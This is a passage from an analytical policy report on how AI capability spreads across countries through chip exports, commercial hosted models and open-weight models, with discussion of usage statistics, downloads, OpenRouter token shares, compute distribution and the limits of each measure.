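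Much of the difference comes from things that no AI supplier controls. In the North, 90.1 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing Microsoft's first-quarter figures for AI use by these shares gives about 31 AI users for every hundred internet users in the North and 23 in the South, which reduces the North's lead from 79 per cent to 30 per cent. The calculation is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages. Electricity reaches 98.1 per cent of people in the North and 88.9 per cent in the South, and the gap in basic digital skills is wider, at 70.1 per cent against 48.2 per cent. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, and a free model helps them no more than an expensive one.

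Language affects AI use even where everyone has a phone. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 70 per cent of questions correctly in English on a standard test of knowledge, but only 50 per cent in Japanese. GPT-5, on a harder test, scored 85 per cent in English and 87 per cent in Japanese. Over the nine months to March 2026, Japan's share of AI users grew by about a third, and South Korea's grew by 43 per cent after models improved in Korean. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, attributes much of the growth to better language skills. But new Japanese government policies took effect in the same period, and country totals cannot separate their effect from that of the better models.

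A route can look better or worse than it is because of the countries it reaches. American companies sell mostly to rich, well-connected countries, which partly explains the high use there. Chinese officials offer open models to countries where almost any technology spreads slowly.

### Use per head of one company's models

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks use of Claude in more than 150 countries. Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

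Totals can hide such differences. Anthropic reports that India accounted for 5.8 per cent of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States. But India's per-capita score two months earlier was 0.27. Use has since become slightly more concentrated, with the twenty leading countries accounting for 48 per cent of per-capita use in the March 2026 index, up from 45 per cent (Anthropic, 2026).

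Anthropic attributes the differences in use between countries mostly to income. It found that a country with 1 per cent higher output per head tends to have 0.7 per cent higher use, so a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reworked the same data and found that the relationship breaks down among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income is therefore a good guide to the difference between Singapore and Nigeria, but not to differences among middle-income countries. American and Chinese suppliers compete hardest in those countries, and a change of policy or price might have the most effect there.

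The index covers only Anthropic, so it no longer counts someone in Jakarta who switches from Claude to Gemini or to a downloaded copy of Qwen. It also misses countries where Anthropic does not sell. Like Microsoft's estimate, it is biased towards the commercial route, but it is much narrower.

Equal use of AI may not benefit all countries equally. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users in spring 2026 and asked what share of their work AI could do on its own. The average answer was about ten percentage points lower in high-income countries. One possible reason is that workers in poorer countries do more of the routine tasks that AI can take over. The respondents did not represent the general public, and only 12 per cent were women, but the results suggest that an additional user in Lagos might gain, or lose, more from AI than one in Singapore.

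### Downloads and derived models

The most widely cited figure for the open route is downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, which have passed one billion, according to Fortune (2026). Qwen has replaced Llama as the most downloaded open model family. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026), a secondary source that relays several studies, gives Chinese models a narrow lead, with 17.1 per cent of developers' downloads to American models' 15.8 per cent. Together, the two shares make up less than a third of all downloads.

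Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. An automated testing system may download the same model a hundred times a day, while a ministry can download it once and use it to serve ten thousand civil servants. Latam-GPT's 891 downloads could conceivably represent more users than a popular model's first million. Download counts also don't show which version people chose, and many choose small models that run on a laptop and are well behind the frontier.

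Derived models, which people make by training a published model further, are better evidence that someone has learned to work with the weights. BestHub counts more than 200,000 derived from Qwen, and cites a Stanford finding from September 2025 that 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models were based on Chinese models. This kind of spread matters because a programmer in Dar es Salaam who adapts a model to Swahili gains a skill as well as a tool. But publishing a derived model takes little effort, and it may go unused.

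The counts also vary widely between models. In a sample from a public leaderboard that ended in March 2025, Jin and colleagues linked 207 follow-up models to a three-billion-weight version of Qwen and 55 to a similar Llama. The order was reversed among models of seven or eight billion weights, where an older Llama had 287 follow-ups and the comparable Qwen had 33.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one account. It counts the tokens each model processes, which measures use better than counting downloads does. Chinese open models had 1.2 per cent of this traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent at their peak in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. By July 2026 they had more than half, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026).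 The investor Tunguz puts the share of open models from all countries at 69.1 per cent of the tokens that can be classed as open or closed.

Price explains much of this. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens for its V4 Flash model, about one thirty-sixth of the $5.00 OpenAI charges for GPT-5.5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already switching to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared.

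Open models also have a larger share of tokens than of revenue because their prices are lower. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimates that tokens from premium suppliers cost 10 to 30 times as much. If closed models charge ten times as much on average, their 31 per cent of the tokens earns 82 per cent of the revenue. This is consistent with Asplund's finding that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese models grew. Suppliers want to know about revenue, but token share may be more useful to an importer concerned with how much work it can get done on a small budget.

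Tokens are also an uneven measure of work. In Anthropic's data on work-related conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many, so one app counts as much as fifteen explanations. Programmers who leave cheap models running for hours can raise open models' share of tokens even if the number of users doesn't grow.

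The biggest problem is that OpenRouter carries only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens and leans towards open models by design, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). That estimate dates from February, and OpenRouter has grown quickly since, but it is still small. Its customers signed up for a service that makes switching easy, so their choices show what price-conscious programmers do when nothing ties them to a supplier, whereas a bank with a five-year Microsoft contract cannot switch as easily.

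OpenRouter's figures also combine the open and commercial routes, since customers pay hosts to run open models. Paid hosting of open models is probably worth more to a poor buyer than either route alone, because competing hosts keep the price down and the buyer doesn't need chips.

### Where the chips are

Computing power is spread far less evenly across countries than AI users are. Epoch AI's figures give the United States 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022, China about 10 per cent and the rest of the world 18 per cent. Per person, the United States has about 75 times as much of this compute as the world outside the two countries. Yet Americans are less than twice as likely as people worldwide to use AI. A great many people outside the United States must therefore be using models that run in another country, which is the strongest evidence that hosted services have spread use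 much further than chip sales have.

Chip counts are the main evidence on the security-filtered route, but they measure it imprecisely. Until November 2026 many countries could import advanced chips without a licence, so the 18 per cent mixes licensed chips with ordinary purchases. It also includes chips that Chinese companies rent in places like Malaysia, and diverted chips may be counted in the wrong country or not at all. The Gulf deals are for hundreds of thousands of chips, but few deliveries have been confirmed. If every licensed order arrives, the Gulf's share could be very different in 2028.

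Hosting a large cluster doesn't necessarily give a country more control over it than any other customer has. The main American cloud companies hold about four-fifths of the H100 equivalents sold since 2022, including many outside the United States.

Chips, however, are the most important measure of a country's ability to build a model. A country can't train a competitive model from scratch without a large cluster of them, no matter how many chatbot accounts or Qwen downloads it has. Nearly two hundred countries share 18 per cent of the world's compute, so few of them have a cluster large enough to try.

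### Do controls encourage open models?

If American controls make buyers unsure of their supply, more of them may turn to open models. Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this in China by combining policy documents, model releases, GitHub activity, research preprints, the preprint authors' company ties, and the full text of US patents.

The best-known result from Jin and colleagues concerns forks, the copies of GitHub projects that developers make in their own accounts. They counted forks in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They used the last week before each event as the baseline, and compared language-model projects with others to control for any general rise in GitHub activity.

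After the events, language-model projects gained an extra 143 China-associated forks (copies) per thousand projects each week, and an extra 12 US-associated forks. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted access to computing power.

The label "China-associated" is imprecise because Jin and colleagues inferred the country from the time of day, assigning forks made in hour 17 or earlier to China and later ones to the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese period lasts eighteen hours, from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, and the American period only six. The Chinese period also covers the whole working day in Berlin and Bangalore and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise spread evenly over the day would therefore add three times as many forks to the Chinese count as to the American one. The actual ratio is about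 twelve, so the length of the period does not explain the whole difference, but a strong reaction among European or Indian developers would be counted as Chinese.

Even with perfect labels, the design could show only that forks rose when policy changed. The dates were not random, and other events around them could also have affected forks. The week before the October 2022 controls fell in China's National Day holiday, so activity was likely to rise afterwards as people returned to work. The comparison with other projects should remove some of that effect. The release of DeepSeek's V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the last event, could have drawn developers to language models by itself. Chinese policy also already favoured open source before the first of these events. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim that the controls caused the change.

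A similar pattern appears in research. After October 2022, Chinese researchers published relatively more than American ones on compressing models, running them efficiently and fitting them onto small devices, as one would expect from researchers short of chips. But the comparison uses numbers of contributions, not shares, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly anyway.

The evidence on who uses Chinese models is more relevant to other countries. Researchers in China and the United States mention these models in the titles and abstracts of preprints at broadly similar rates. Researchers with ties to companies also cite models from both countries, with a modest preference for their own country's. Scientists seem to choose a model mostly because it is useful and easy to get, though a mention does not prove that anyone ran it. On GitHub, people in both countries began copying DeepSeek's R1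 and other open models at about the same pace, but copying levelled off sooner in the United States. The GitHub finding depends on the same division of the day, so the same caution applies.

Patents are the exception, since US patents and applications often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that lawyers and compliance departments keep Chinese names out of the documents, in which case patents understate how much American companies rely on Chinese models. Publication delay may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes an application eighteen months after filing, so an invention that used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would usually not appear before July 2026. If Chinese models are still missing in 2028, deliberate omission will be a much more convincing explanation.

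### Why a ranking is premature

The three routes have not had the same opportunity to spread capability. The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious plan for security-filtered diffusion, was never enforced, and its replacement took effect only on 19 November 2026. The US government named its 33 export consortia three days earlier, so none of the adoption figures reflect their sales. Companies have been selling hosted models since before ChatGPT, through cloud businesses that already had foreign customers. The market route's lead in users shows how far an established industry can spread capability, but it can't be used to judge the new programme.

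The measures also have no common unit. If a country gains 10,000 chips, a million chatbot users and 50,000 downloads in a year, the data don't show which of these added most to what its people can do. The three may overlap, since the chatbot may run on the new chips and some of the downloads may be the software behind the chatbot. Adding them up could therefore count the same activity more than once.

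The November chip rule could provide a better test of licensing's effect than a league table of users, because in the five countries it singles out, local data-centre companies need a licence that American ones do not. Researchers could compare how fast the two groups grow there with how fast they grow in similar countries that are not on the list, such as Vietnam or Colombia. The comparison would be imperfect because BIS chose the five countries on suspicion of diversion.

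### Wide use or the best model

The most important measure depends on whether the political scientist Jeffrey Ding is right that wide use of a general-purpose technology matters more than inventing it first. Ding cites the late nineteenth century, when German companies led the world in chemicals but the United States pulled ahead, partly because it had many ordinary engineers who could use new machine tools in factories. He also cites the late twentieth century, when Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

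If AI follows the same pattern, Americans should worry less about their three-month lead over Chinese open models and more about ranking 21st in AI use. Importers could then gain most of the benefit without training a frontier model. Ding's argument supports the commercial and open routes, which let thousands of firms experiment without first asking a government for permission.

The main objection is that those earlier technologies improved slowly, so a rival had decades to copy an invention before the inventor could gain much from it. AI is improving much faster, and if the best models do a large part of the work of developing the next ones, a leader can get further ahead without spreading them beyond its own laboratories. The size of the lead then depends on how fast ability grows. If ability doubled every four months, a model 93 days behind would have about 60 per cent of the leader's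 ability. If it doubled every month, the same delay would leave it with about 12 per cent.

This objection is strongest in fields such as hacking, weapons research and AI development, where a few specialists with the best model can do a great deal. It is weaker for hospitals, schools and small businesses, where training staff and reorganising work take years however good the model is. Most importing countries are not competing at the frontier, so Ding's measure usually suits them better. A government that fears a cyberattack by a better-equipped neighbour has more reason to care about being a few months behind.

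| Route | Availability | Use | Ability to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-filtered diffusion | Narrowest: approved buyers only, with large promises to the Gulf and few confirmed deliveries | No good measure; the UAE leads the world, but did so before its largest chip deals could have had much effect | Most promising for large-scale training, since it can supply very large clusters, but no importer has yet used one to reach the frontier |
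| Market diffusion | Wide: most people with internet access, where companies choose to sell | Furthest: accounts for most of the roughly one billion people who used AI in a quarter | Weak through hosted models, which stay with the provider; stronger for buyers who can rent or buy many chips |
| Open diffusion | Widest for models, at no charge; provides no chips | Strong among programmers, with 69% of classifiable OpenRouter tokens; unknown on private machines | Furthest for adapting models, with more than 200,000 based on Qwen; does not supply what a country needs to train a new one |
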